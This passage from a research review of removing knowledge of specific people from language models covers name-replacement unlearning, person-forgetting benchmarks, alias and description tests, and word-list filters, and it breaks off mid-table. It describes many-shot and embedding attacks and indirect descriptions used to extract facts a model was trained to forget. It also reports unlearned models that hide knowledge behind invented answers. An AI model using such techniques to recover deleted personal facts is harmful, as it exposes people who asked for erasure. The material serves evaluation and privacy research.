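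Llama-2 learned from texts written in only one world, so it has no predictions for a Wattenbach born in New York. It may have some for someone else who was born there, so replacing Wattenbach's name with that person's gives an estimate of *p*(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *E* = *e*) for a different *e*. On this account, the 2023 method is a special case that uses a single alternative world.

In practice, Liu and colleagues departed from the derivation by having GPT-4 make up random names, such as Ann Drummond, Najaf Mansoor and Elsa Nordström, because they found that lesser-known names worked better. The model can hardly retrieve a life story for a name it has never seen, so it has to guess from the sound of the name and the rest of the passage. This is arguably closer to ignorance than giving another person's biography would be.

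Names also carry hints about people. Someone who had never heard of Wilhelm Wattenbach would still guess that he was German, and the direct connection should preserve that guess. When Liu and colleagues replaced book titles, they kept such hints by having GPT-4 turn "Shale Stories" into titles like "Slate Tales", so that the model could still infer what the book was about. For people, they used the same 20 names whoever the target was, so a German historian is sometimes given a name that doesn't sound German, such as Najaf Mansoor.

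### Averaging, changing the name back and an added instruction

Liu and colleagues started each training example the way the 2023 method did, by replacing the target's name in the document and running the original model on the result. They then made three changes.

They repeat the step with 20 names and average the predictions, giving each name the same weight. Suppose that for each name the model gives 40% to a different town and 10% to an admission that it doesn't know. With a single name, the town is the most likely answer. In the average of 20, each town has only 2% and the admission still has 10%, so the admission becomes the most likely answer. Liu and colleagues tested different numbers of names, with 30 runs for each setting. With more names, the models invented less about the target, as in the example, and the results varied less from run to run.

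Liu and colleagues also change the name back in the output. After processing a passage about Paul Marston, the original model tends to predict "Marston" where the document has "Wattenbach", so they move that probability to "Wattenbach". The 2023 method instead left repeated names out of the training and lowered the scores of the substitutes. To show what happens when the name isn't changed back, they replaced the name of Dany Robin, a French actress, with "Donald Trump". When asked for Robin's birth name, the resulting model gave Trump's.

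The last change is to put the instruction "Complete the following passage about", followed by the replacement name, before the text. The instruction was added because replacing a name leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A passage about Paul Marston, the German historian born in Rantzau in 1819, still describes Wattenbach. That description is a reference no list of names contains, and a model that recognises him from it will predict the true facts. When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction, their models made up more answers and were less resistant to attempts to extract the facts. The instruction evidently helps, but they didn't measure how often the original model recognised the person despite the new name.

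A copy of the model, the student, then learns to imitate the averaged predictions on the original page. It receives the same instruction with Wattenbach's own name in it. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the student learns the whole distribution rather than only the most likely token. The method uses no reinforced model. Training took less than ten minutes on two graphics processors.

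Liu and colleagues also tried training on fictitious biographies of the targets, again written by GPT-4. The models forgot the real facts almost as well. A company could therefore act on a deletion request without first collecting accurate information about the person who made it.

### Finding the mentions, and sentences that end with the name

Changing the name back requires knowing where the document refers to the target. A page may call him "Wilhelm Wattenbach" once and "Wattenbach" or "he" from then on. Liu and colleagues found these places with coreference software, which groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same person. The software is more flexible than a fixed list because it uses context, so it can in principle link a nickname or a phrase such as "the historian" to the man. But it works on one document at a time, so it can't find an expression that the document doesn't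 contain. When it misses a reference that is in the document, the student learns to switch to Marston at that point.

A deeper problem is that the causal account assumes the input influences the output, which is not true of every sentence. In a counterexample from Liu and colleagues, the input is "Germany is the birth country of" and the output is "Wattenbach". The sentence mentions Germany rather than France because it is about Wattenbach, so the output influences the input and the formula no longer applies. They expect this to be rare in their training data, because most sentences on a Wikipedia page begin with the person's name. Where it does happen, they suggest rewriting the document in the style of Wikipedia. They base this idea on the fictitious biographies but did not test it separately.

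Rewriting can repair a training document, but it can't change what users type, and a user can enter a description that leads to a name. "The German historian born in Rantzau in 1819 was" contains no name to replace, so the original model and the student process the same words, apart from the added instruction. If the original model predicts "Wattenbach", the student learns to do the same. If it predicts "Marston" because of the instruction, the change-back step turns the prediction into "Wattenbach" anyway. Nothing in the procedure discourages predicting the name, so a model could stop producing "Rantzau" when given Wattenbach's name but still produce "Wattenbach" when given the description.

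Liu and colleagues did train against names in another experiment, which used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors and their books. A model that has never heard of an author should find the surname hard to predict from the first name, so they took the prediction for each part of a name from a text in which the earlier part was different. They describe this addition for TOFU, not for the real people.

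### A benchmark of little-known people

The researchers built a benchmark of real people called Wikipedia Person Unlearning, or WPU. They started with people listed in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and kept those whose pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. The limit was meant to exclude celebrities, because knowledge about them is spread over so many documents and tied to so many other subjects that the researchers considered it impractical to remove without damaging the model.

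GPT-4 wrote up to 20 short-answer questions from each page, such as what position Wattenbach held at Berlin (professor of history). Every question had to contain the person's full name. Liu and colleagues put the questions to Llama-2-7B-chat without the page, threw out those it got wrong, and dropped anyone with fewer than four left. This gave 100 people and 476 questions, an average of fewer than five per person. The filter ensured that Llama-2 could already answer questions about these people when given their full names, which a test of forgetting requires.

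Another 1,826 questions cover subjects linked from the targets' pages, such as Rantzau, and 493 cover popular figures such as Elon Musk. Both sets test whether the model retains the knowledge it should.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, support the choice of obscure people. They argue that realistic requests come from people with a moderate online presence, and criticise another benchmark for using 200 well-known figures. They also found a gap in WPU, which has questions about places and institutions linked to a target but none about similar people. For Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian among the targets, it would cover Florence but not other Italian humanists such as Petrarch. For 20 of the targets, they added questions about people in the same profession. They did not test name replacement on the extended set, so it remains unknown whether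 making a model forget Varchi also removes some of its knowledge of others in his profession.

### Results against the 2023 method

The main score, unlearning efficacy, combines the share of the correct answer's wording that is missing from the model's response with GPT-4's rating of how well the response protects the facts. Higher is better. The table gives the scores for forgetting two people at a time, including scores on questions in other languages and under two attacks. The many-shot attack puts up to 100 answered questions about other people before the real one, to make the model more likely to answer. The embedding attack optimises extra input vectors until the model starts its response as if it were going to comply.

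| Method | English | Spanish | French | Many-shot attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 method, names only | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| New method, one name | 87.1 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| New method, 20 names | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 75.8 |
| Instruction to forget, no training | 82.9 | 90.1 | 84.9 | 5.0 | 29.7 |

The new method beats the old one by about ten points on ordinary questions, but nearly all of that lead disappears under the embedding attack. The bottom row shows that an instruction gives little protection against someone determined to get around it.

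Averaging over 20 names doesn't improve efficacy over a single name, but it does improve the model's responses. In a separate set of scores, GPT-4 rated response quality at 0.86 with 20 names and 0.63 with one. When asked about Varchi's professions, the model trained with one name called him a Swiss-Italian physician, and the model trained with the reimplemented 2023 method called him a Swiss-Italian mathematician. The model trained with 20 names replied that it couldn't find anyone called Benedetto Varchi. It still gave correct information about the wool and silk of Montevarchi, a town linked from his page.

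Lynch and colleagues found that the released WHP model still answered trivia questions about the novels. One of their explanations was that its training had changed how the model continued a text but not how it answered questions. Liu and colleagues also trained only on running text, yet their models' answers did change, even with the older method. Wikipedia pages may be better training material than novels. Almost every sentence on a Wikipedia page goes from a name to a fact, much as a question does, while novels rarely state facts such as an owl's name so directly.

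The comparison with the 2023 method isn't quite fair, because the version that Liu and colleagues rebuilt lacks the reinforced model. The table shows an improvement over plain name replacement, but the improvement over the original method may be smaller or larger.

Unlike the test on 100 real people, TOFU allowed a comparison with a retrained model. The authors it covers are invented, so a researcher can train one model on all of them and another with some left out. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, both new versions came closer to the retrained model than the older method did, and the version with one name came closest. Averaging over 20 names flattens the predictions, whereas a model never trained on an author still gives some answers a higher probability than others. Using 20 names therefore makes a model better at indicating what it doesn't know, but less like one that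 never learned about the author.

### An outside test of the version with one name

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tested a version with one name at a time on ten of the benchmark's people, using the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They had the model write passages about other people and put Wattenbach's name into those, instead of putting another name into Wattenbach's page.

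Their version declined to answer only 9% of the questions, compared with 82% for the version with one name in Liu and colleagues' own scores. It usually made up an answer instead. On questions with five choices it was right 37% of the time, compared with 74% for the original model and 20% for guessing. For one pair of people, its score rose from 49% to 72% after unlearning. On yes-or-no questions about the targets it always answered "yes", including when asked whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and it would have given the same answer for any other town. It also placed Rantzau in the state of New York, which is the kind of loss that targeted unlearning is supposed to prevent.

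Sun and colleagues call this obfuscation because the false facts are added on top of the true one, which the model can still pick out when a list of choices excludes the false ones. The five-choice results support this for at least some of the ten people. Their other criterion, that a model which has truly forgotten will decline to answer, is more doubtful. Whether a model declines depends on how it handles unfamiliar names, and the comparison on TOFU suggests that a model without the information can still guess confidently. They tested their own variant, not the one with 20 names, so the 9% isn't evidence against the 20-name variant.

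### Nine people with an alias

Liu and colleagues added the alias test in a later version of their paper, which first appeared in July 2024. They asked GPT-4 for aliases of the people in the benchmark, checked the suggestions by hand, and found aliases for nine of them. Their example is José Batlle y Ordóñez, a president of Uruguay also known as Pepe Batlle. They then replaced the names in the questions with the aliases and measured efficacy again.

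| Method | Original name | Alias | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 90.13 | 89.72 | −0.41 |
| Negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative | 77.29 | 77.63 | +0.34 |
| Training to refuse | 85.63 | 82.83 | −2.80 |
| Lowering the score of the true token | 85.67 | 85.28 | −0.39 |
| 2023 method, names only | 72.16 | 86.19 | +14.03 |
| New method, one name | 85.95 | 89.06 | +3.11 |
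| New method, 20 names | 84.13 | 88.90 | +4.77 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust to a change of name. This is true in the narrow sense that someone who asked these models about Pepe Batlle would, on average, have learned little or nothing more than someone who used his full name. That is useful to know for a person who has asked for deletion.

All three methods that replace names scored higher on the alias than on the name, and the 2023 method gained 14 points. This doesn't show that the forgetting spread from the name to the alias, because it would be odd if training on one name had erased more of what the model knew under another. More likely, Llama-2 never knew some of these people by their aliases. It would then have failed those questions before any unlearning, and a failure counts as successful forgetting.

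The table omits the original model's scores, which would settle this. The full-name questions don't need them, because Liu and colleagues kept only questions that Llama-2 had answered correctly, but they did not repeat that filter for the aliases. If the original Llama-2 had scored 85 on the alias questions, the new method's 88.90 would be an improvement of about four points, and the 2023 method's 86.19 an improvement of about one. If it had scored 20, the same figures would be strong evidence that forgetting spreads to aliases. Running this test would have taken Liu and colleagues little extra work, since they already had the model and the questions.

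The other rows suggest that the truth may lie somewhere in between. If Llama-2 had known nothing at all under the aliases, every method should have scored about the same on them, but negative preference optimisation came out about 9 to 11 points below the three methods that replace names. Perhaps the model did know a few of the nine by their aliases. Or the method's garbled answers happened to overlap with the correct ones. (Its reply about Benedetto Varchi was about Pope Benedict XVI.)

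Nine people is also a very small sample. Each had at least four questions, so the test had at least 36 questions, or about 43 if these people were typical of the benchmark. Each person accounts for roughly a ninth of the score, so two people whom Llama-2 didn't identify by alias could produce most of the 14-point rise. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error.

"Pepe Batlle" is a weak test because it shares a surname with the full name. Wikipedia pages usually refer to people by surname after the opening, so the training probably changed the model's predictions after "Batlle" many times. Some of the aliases also appeared in the training pages, though not often. An alias that shares no word with the name and never appears in the document would be a harder test, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether any of the nine met both conditions.

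The limit on page views also excluded the people whose aliases a model is most likely to know. Few people with under 2,000 views a month have a nickname as famous as "The Boy Who Lived". This selection is reasonable for ordinary privacy requests, and France's data protection authority accepts that a developer may refuse a request from a public figure. But the result may not hold for a singer with a stage name, or for Harry Potter. It also doesn't show how well the full 2023 method, with its reinforced model, would have handled aliases.

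Every question in the test still used a fixed name and asked for a fact. None described a person and asked who it was, and the training does not change the name in that direction. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) introduced a test set for this, using the full Wikipedia articles of 60 people with every mention of the person masked, so that a model has to recover the name from the surrounding text. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) separates the two kinds of reference, with one set of prompts that use only aliases and another that use only descriptions.

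## Reaching unlearned people without their names: two studies from 2026

Liu and colleagues' nine-alias test still gave the model a fixed name for each person. Two studies from 2026 instead referred to people by descriptions, clues and facts with the name removed. Neither tested name replacement, but the training material in both consisted of prompts that name the target, so the results are evidence about name-centred unlearning in general.

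### A direction inside the model

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues published *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* in January 2026 and revised it in May. They targeted 11 music acts, including Taylor Swift, Eminem and the band Queen. Their method, the Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF), looks for a person in the model's activations, or hidden states.

The researchers turned 604 facts into 5,824 prompts such as "Tell me Beyoncé's occupation". For each act, they averaged the activations from prompts about it and subtracted the average from other prompts, most of them about the other acts:

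$$d = \mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{pos}}) - \mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{neg}})$$

The result *d* is a direction. When the activations lie unusually far along it, the model is probably processing text about that act. A small added module then weakens the part of the activations that lies along *d* and leaves the rest alone. How strongly it acts depends on *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the activations exceed their normal position along *d*:

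$$g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.6\,(z-3)}}$$

The module works at 4% of its full strength at *z* = 1, 50% at *z* = 3, and 96% at *z* = 5. Text about other subjects should therefore pass through almost unchanged.

The last step makes the effect permanent. The researchers collected the model's answers with and without the module, then trained a small set of extra parameters to prefer the suppressed answers. They added a penalty on the name itself. If *V* is a set of up to 12 tokens from the name, *pₜ*(*v*) the probability of token *v* at position *t*, and *T* the number of positions, the penalty is

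$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log\Big(1-\sum_{v\in V} p_t(v)\Big)$$

A position where the name tokens have a total probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, while one where they have 1% adds only 0.01.

This method could in principle reach references that nobody listed. If "Slim Shady" produces the same internal state as "Eminem", weakening that state affects both. But every prompt used to find the direction *d* contained the act's standard name, so *d* might represent the name more than the person.

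### Recovery rates

Mahmood and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,474 prompts. Some used aliases such as "T. Swift". Others gave a description ("a South Asian vocalist associated with romantic songs in Bollywood cinema") or a quiz clue about a Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady. The masked-name prompts replaced the name with a placeholder, followed by a description such as "a pop singer with re-recorded albums". The set also included direct requests for a profile of the act, so the overall results do not measure only whether the model can identify people without their names.

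A response counted as recovery if it contained a known name or alias, if it contained at least 15% of the keywords associated with the act, or if the model gave the act's tokens an average probability of at least 2% over eight steps of generation.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Responses with a name or alias | Share of keywords present | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 31.95% | 16.53% | 63.89% |
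| OPT-OUT | 21.78% | 13.57% | 54.41% |
| LUNAR | 33.99% | 16.08% | 70.22% |
| ReGLU | 9.57% | 18.28% | 72.12% |
| SimNPO | 36.23% | 21.46% | 74.63% |
| ERUF | 9.54% | 4.63% | 20.15% |

Three of the four rival methods had a higher recovery rate than the untouched model. Most of them had not erased the names, so this result does not show that they removed the names but left the descriptions working. In a separate test, the model still produced the target's name in 73% of its responses after SimNPO, 56% after LUNAR and 50% after OPT-OUT. Mahmood and colleagues note that they did not tune these methods against indirect prompts.

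ReGLU is the useful comparison. It cut the rate in that separate test to 1.5%, and in the recovery test its responses named the act about as rarely as ERUF's did. Yet they contained four times as large a share of the keywords. A tester who searched only for names would have rated the two methods equal. ReGLU also did a lot of damage, raising the model's perplexity on unrelated text by 51%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.)

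An appendix reports results for prompts that use an alias separately. With these prompts, Llama named the act in 78.6% of responses before ERUF and 16.1% afterwards. For direct requests for a profile, the rate fell from 82.2% to zero, and for factual questions from 72.0% to 2.0%. The forgetting had spread to the aliases, but less completely than to the standard names. Unlike the nine-alias test, this one includes the original model's score, but a response could apparently count as a hit just by repeating "T. Swift" from the prompt.

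The best evidence comes from an audit in which the researchers removed the standard name from the prompts. The share of responses with a name or alias fell from 31.1% to 7.0%, and the share of keywords from 17.9% to 4.7%. The name-token penalty could explain the first drop, since it discourages the model from writing the name in any context, but it explains the second less easily. So at least for these 11 very famous acts, training on prompts with the standard name weakened much of what the model produced when the name was absent. However, the audit is incomplete, because the reported results cover only 750 of its 1,415 prompts.

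The method worked less well in some cases. After ERUF, Qwen 8B named the target in only 3.3% of its responses, but the probability of the associated keywords in the first ten tokens was 11 times as high as before. Mahmood and colleagues class this as obfuscation. The ratio may overstate the problem because it compares very small numbers. In one Llama run, where the module reacted to weaker signals, the probability rose 15-fold, but only from about 0.001% to 0.02%. The default settings had lowered this probability by more than 90%, so ERUF's effect depends heavily on its settings. The researchers claim only to have weakened the model's internal trace of a person, not to have deleted it.

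### Linking two facts about an unnamed person

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests models with questions and answers that never contain the person's name. In one example, "the subject" founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the model has to choose which of four other statements is about the same person. The correct one describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The model is meant to identify Jeff Bezos from Blue Origin and then recall his link to Amazon. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

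The benchmark covers 481 people in technology, tennis and acting. About half the questions are about people in the top tenth of a popularity ranking, and the rest are about people in the bottom tenth. Maharjan and Liu revised the questions twice because models had found shortcuts, using the word "she" to rule out options about men and dates to rule out people from another era. The final version replaces pronouns with "the subject" and takes the wrong options from people of the same gender and roughly the same generation. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 57% on famous actors before these revisions and 44% after them.

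Models can probably still take the shortcut of picking the statement that best fits the question's subject matter, because two facts about the same person often concern similar matters. For obscure people in technology, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% without the name, more than twice the rate of guessing, and exactly the same when Maharjan and Liu put the name back into the question. Presumably the model often used this shortcut, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has identified anyone.

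### Elon Musk after unlearning

Maharjan and Liu trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to forget Elon Musk, using 300 questions and answers that always named him. They tried gradient ascent both on its own and with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour on other data, a combination called gradient difference. They also tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent, with the same penalty.

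The name-free test includes only questions that the original model had answered correctly by explicitly identifying Musk, which is why the original scores are 100%. In the table, direct recall is the overlap between the model's wording and the reference answers when the question names Musk. A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a question before answering.

| Model and method | Direct recall | Correct without the name | Musk named in trace | Correct on people to be kept | Perplexity on general text |
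|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.311 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.282 | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| NPO | 0.112 | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama, original | 0.288 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.099 | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.104 | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
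| NPO | 0.130 | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

In the NPO row for Qwen, direct recall fell by almost two-thirds, but the model still chose the right statement 64.9% of the time and wrote Musk's name in 92.2% of its traces. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, it knew about 53% of the answers ((0.649 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.53). All of Qwen's percentages for Musk after unlearning fit a set of 77 questions, so 64.9% and 92.2% are probably 50 and 71 questions. With so few questions, the 64.9% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

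Maharjan and Liu call this an illusion of forgetting, in which the method blocks answers to questions that use the name while the knowledge survives. The traces support this claim, but the accuracy scores are harder to interpret because Qwen also got worse on people it was supposed to remember. NPO lowered accuracy by 35 points for Musk and by 24 points for those people, so only about 11 points of the drop were specific to Musk. General damage could account for the rest.

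Direct recall also dropped for the people to be kept, with overlap falling from 0.272 to 0.102. Even after a much lighter round of NPO, overlap on questions about Musk was down to 0.100, but perplexity on the reference answers rose only from 2.53 to 2.75. The model still gave the old answers almost the same probability as before, so it had probably changed its style of response without forgetting much. The version in the table did suppress the answers about Musk, with a perplexity of 2,531, but it also raised perplexity for the people to be kept from 3.2 to 466.

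By this measure, gradient ascent and gradient difference hardly changed Qwen's direct recall. The contrast between forgetting people when they are named and remembering them when they are not therefore depends mostly on the NPO results.

Llama forgot more. When Musk wasn't named, its accuracy dropped to between 35% and 40%, not far above guessing, and after two of the three methods his name almost never appeared in its traces. But its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember also fell, to between 36.5% and 52%, and its perplexity on general text rose at least fivefold. After NPO, it did about as badly on those people as on Musk, so the unlearning was hardly specific to him.

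The training data helps to explain why Qwen continued to name Musk. Every training question contained "Elon Musk", so the training did nothing to discourage the model from writing his name after a description, as in Liu and colleagues' revised method. In one trace that Maharjan and Liu print, the unlearned Qwen is given the fact that the subject founded the Boring Company, identifies him as Musk, mentions his investment in SolarCity and picks the correct option.

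### Famous and obscure people

Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment on Qwen with people from the other groups. The Musk results stand for famous people in technology.

| Field | Famous: correct | Famous: named in trace | Obscure: correct | Obscure: named in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

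For famous actors, the unlearned model wrote the forgotten name in 76.7% of its traces but answered only 36.6% of the questions correctly. It seems to have recognised the person from the description but often failed to connect the name with another fact. One would expect this from training that penalises facts after a name but does not target the step from description to name.

With obscure people, the model did well without ever writing the name. Maharjan and Liu think the model links the facts to each other directly, without identifying the person. They consider this a worse privacy risk than a trace that contains the name, because a name filter would not catch it. If they are right, unlearning a private individual could leave linked facts that an attacker could piece together.

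Matching by subject matter would produce the same pattern without any leak. Testing a model that had never learned about these people could show how high matching alone can score, but the study didn't do this. The samples may also be very small, as scores of 90.0%, 60.0% and 62.5% could come from as few as ten, five and eight questions. The zeros are hard to interpret because the results for obscure people don't include how often the original model named them.

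### What a name in the trace can prove

Maharjan and Liu tested whether Qwen relied on the names in its traces. They took 50 questions that it had answered correctly and instructed it not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. (Since 63% of 50 is not a whole number, this may be an average over several runs.) Maharjan and Liu regard the fall as causal evidence that the model uses the name to connect the two facts.

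The name probably helps. But the 100% again comes from selecting questions the model had got right, and any awkward instruction might have caused some of the loss. A second run with an irrelevant ban, such as one on mentioning years, would have separated the two effects. The 63% is also far above guessing, and by the same correction as before, the model still knew about half the answers without writing the name.

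*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) had already reported that a reasoning trace can reveal sensitive information about the target even when the final answer does not. It also reported that forcing the model to begin with an empty thought did not reliably prevent this.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, examined what such a trace proves. They taught a reasoning model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and then applied NPO to its final answers only. The phrase still appeared in 83% of traces but in only 60% of answers, which could mean that the model retained a memory missing from some answers. They then replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence, without changing the parameters. The phrase appeared in 37% of answers in one training run and in all of them in another. The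 gap therefore depended partly on the text before the answer, and they conclude that it neither proves nor rules out a hidden memory in the parameters.

Their warning applies only partly to *ShadowBench*. Li, Fan and Zhuang trained their model to repeat each biography in its trace, and their prompts supplied the first six tokens of the phrase, whereas Maharjan and Liu's prompts supply no part of Musk's name. A model that writes "Elon Musk" after reading about the Boring Company has most likely kept the connection between them, though the percentage of such traces doesn't measure how much else it knows about him.

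The model could also be guessing. The prompt instructs it to work out whom the question and each option describe, and to guess if unsure. Musk is an obvious guess for almost any technology entrepreneur. Counting how often the unlearned model names him in questions about other people would have shown how much guessing matters.

### Models that have forgotten nothing

Maharjan and Liu also ran their test on models that nobody had trained to forget anything. The table compares the models' accuracy on questions with and without the name. They tested the two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April and May 2026.

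| People | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 74.5% → 62.0% | 97.6% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 96.1% |
| Technology, obscure | 56.7% → 56.7% | 89.1% → 76.6% | 91.6% → 80.7% |
| Acting, famous | 54.1% → 44.0% | 96.8% → 95.4% | 99.1% → 98.5% |
| Acting, obscure | 40.3% → 41.0% | 77.6% → 56.9% | 78.4% → 61.7% |

Both commercial models lost the most on obscure actors, 20.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude. On famous actors, they lost 1.5 points or less without the name, although Maharjan and Liu call it a "mandatory" trigger for recalling facts about famous people. The name matters most when a capable model has learned a good deal about someone but has rarely encountered the facts together.

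Any test of unlearning that leaves out the name therefore needs the original model's score on the same prompts, which the nine-alias test lacked.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found similar gaps between different names for the same subject. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. They then asked 13 models the same factual questions, using different names for the subject. Changes in spelling or punctuation seldom affected whether an answer was right, but aliases and abbreviations often did, and initials were especially difficult. Pythia-12B, an openly documented research model, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but described Jack Back, his pseudonym, as an actor.

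Sometimes the alias worked better. The same model named the right sport when asked about Pepillo II but the wrong one when asked about José García Castro, the same player's standard name. A test that keeps only the facts a model can recall under the standard name, as Liu and colleagues' benchmark does, would miss such a fact.

Nishida and colleagues also compared accuracy with how often names occur in the training data. Models did better when the name in the question was common, and also when the person or thing was mentioned often across all its names. Knowledge therefore seems to be partly shared between names and partly tied to each one. This fits the ERUF results, where forgetting extended to aliases but was less complete for them.

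### Word lists inside the measurements

Both unlearning studies tried to cover more than the name, but both still used lists of words to decide whether they had succeeded. ERUF's training penalises up to 12 name tokens. Its recovery rule needs a list of known aliases and a list of keywords. Its measure of early keyword probability uses up to ten keywords and fills any gaps with pieces of the name. *ShadowBench* searches each trace for a set of identifying tokens, such as the person's full name.

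A gap in such a list makes a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. If the list for Musk contained only his full name, a trace in which the model called him only "the head of Tesla" would count as not mentioning him. Some of the zeros for obscure people could have occurred because the model used a short form or a description instead of the full name.

Lists can also produce false alarms. The 11 acts in the ERUF study include Queen and Drake, whose names are also ordinary English words. A response about a monarch could count as naming the band, and a penalty on the token "queen" could make the model less likely to write about monarchs.

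The worst case is a reference missing from both the training list and the scoring list. This risk also arose when GPT-4 helped build the Harry Potter dictionary and then graded the completions. Multiple-choice questions can be scored without spotting names in the output, but they test only the descriptions that someone thought to include.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) judges answers with a language model instead of a word search, so a paraphrase can count as a leak. The benchmark asks about each fact in several ways. One question names the topic, asking how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. An indirect version asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. The indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its questions elicits it. An average over all the questions, as in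 the ERUF and *ShadowBench* results, could almost hide a leak from a single indirect question.

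## Can a list of names and descriptions be complete?

Somebody has to write every list of names and descriptions, whether it contains the words to replace, the words to penalise or the words that count as a leak. Some gaps in these lists are oversights that a more careful search would fix, and others are unavoidable. Whether a gap is avoidable depends on how the list was made and on whether the missing reference is an alias or a description.

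### How developers make the lists

Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 compile their dictionary from random passages. A term could drop out because GPT-4 didn't recognise it as peculiar to the books, or because GPT-4 never received a passage that contained it. The size of the second risk is easy to work out. If GPT-4 received a share *f* of all the passages, and a term occurs in *k* of them, the chance that it received none of those *k* is about

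$$(1-f)^k$$

The two researchers don't say how much of the text they sampled. If it was half, GPT-4 would have missed half of the terms that occur in a single passage, but only 3% of those that occur in five. Most of the missing terms would be rare, so missing them matters less, because a model has had little chance to learn from them. But a term that is rare in the novels can be common elsewhere. Fans, journalists and film studios also coin names, and even sampling the novels in full wouldn't find those.

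The word counts that Eldan and Russinovich suggested as an alternative would presumably pick out short phrases that are much more common in the books than in ordinary English. They could catch "The Boy Who Lived" if the novels repeat it often enough. They would miss a description that the author words differently each time, because each wording is counted separately. "The boy with the scar" and "the scarred boy" don't share two consecutive words. Lowering the threshold for how distinctive a phrase must be would catch more of these descriptions, but also many phrases that only reflect the author's habits.

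A more recent method starts from the model's own answers instead of a text. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, wanted Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to forget famous people such as Stephen King. They asked the model ready-made questions about each person, then gave its answers to GPT-4 and prompted it to list up to 100 names, titles, places and other items specific to that person, leaving out generic words such as "book" and "author". They checked the results by hand and kept the 50 most descriptive items. They then trained Phi-3-Mini by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an answer that contained no listed item and 0 otherwise.

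A list made this way reflects what the model produces, so it leaves out aliases the model has never learned. But it can contain only what the questions elicited, and the instruction to avoid generic words rules out most descriptions. Zaradoukas and colleagues concede that a concept missing from the list can leave the forgetting incomplete, and that their reward doesn't cover paraphrases of the listed items.

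Their matching rule leaves another gap. In their example, the entry "rich man" counts only if an answer contains both words, so "man" alone is not penalized. By the same rule, the entry "Stephen King" would not match an answer that used only "King".

Two of their sample answers show how a model trained against a list can still reveal what it was supposed to forget. Asked for the debut single of the singer Marie Osmond, the original model correctly answered "Paper Roses" and the trained model answered "Paper Rosie". If the title was on the list, that answer would have earned the full reward, though anyone who knew the song would recognise it. Another question asked for the pen name of "the mastermind behind 'The Stand'", a novel by King. The original model correctly answered "Richard Bachman", and the trained model answered "Stephen King". The trained model no longer gave the pen name, but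 it still linked the novel to the man it was supposed to forget, and a scorer looking for "Richard Bachman" would have recorded a success.

On average, the overlap with the correct answers fell modestly, from 0.52 to 0.42 on direct questions and from 0.60 to 0.48 on questions designed to get around the unlearning. For King alone, the researchers also had five other language models write the list. The overlap after unlearning then ranged from 0.20 to 0.34 on direct questions and from 0.40 to 0.56 on the harder ones. Zaradoukas and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on any particular model. But both ranges are wider than the average improvement, so which model writes the list may matter a good deal. With only one person tested, the variation could also be chance.

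### Checking for names while the model runs

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use a list without retraining the model. Software checks each answer and blocks any that contains a listed name. If a new nickname turns up, the company can add it within minutes.

Thaker and colleagues compared plain name matching with three filters based on language models, using the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The model-based filters had to decide whether a text concerned any of the listed people.

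| Filter | Blocked, 2 authors listed | Blocked, 10 authors | Blocked, 20 authors | Other questions answered correctly, 20 authors listed |
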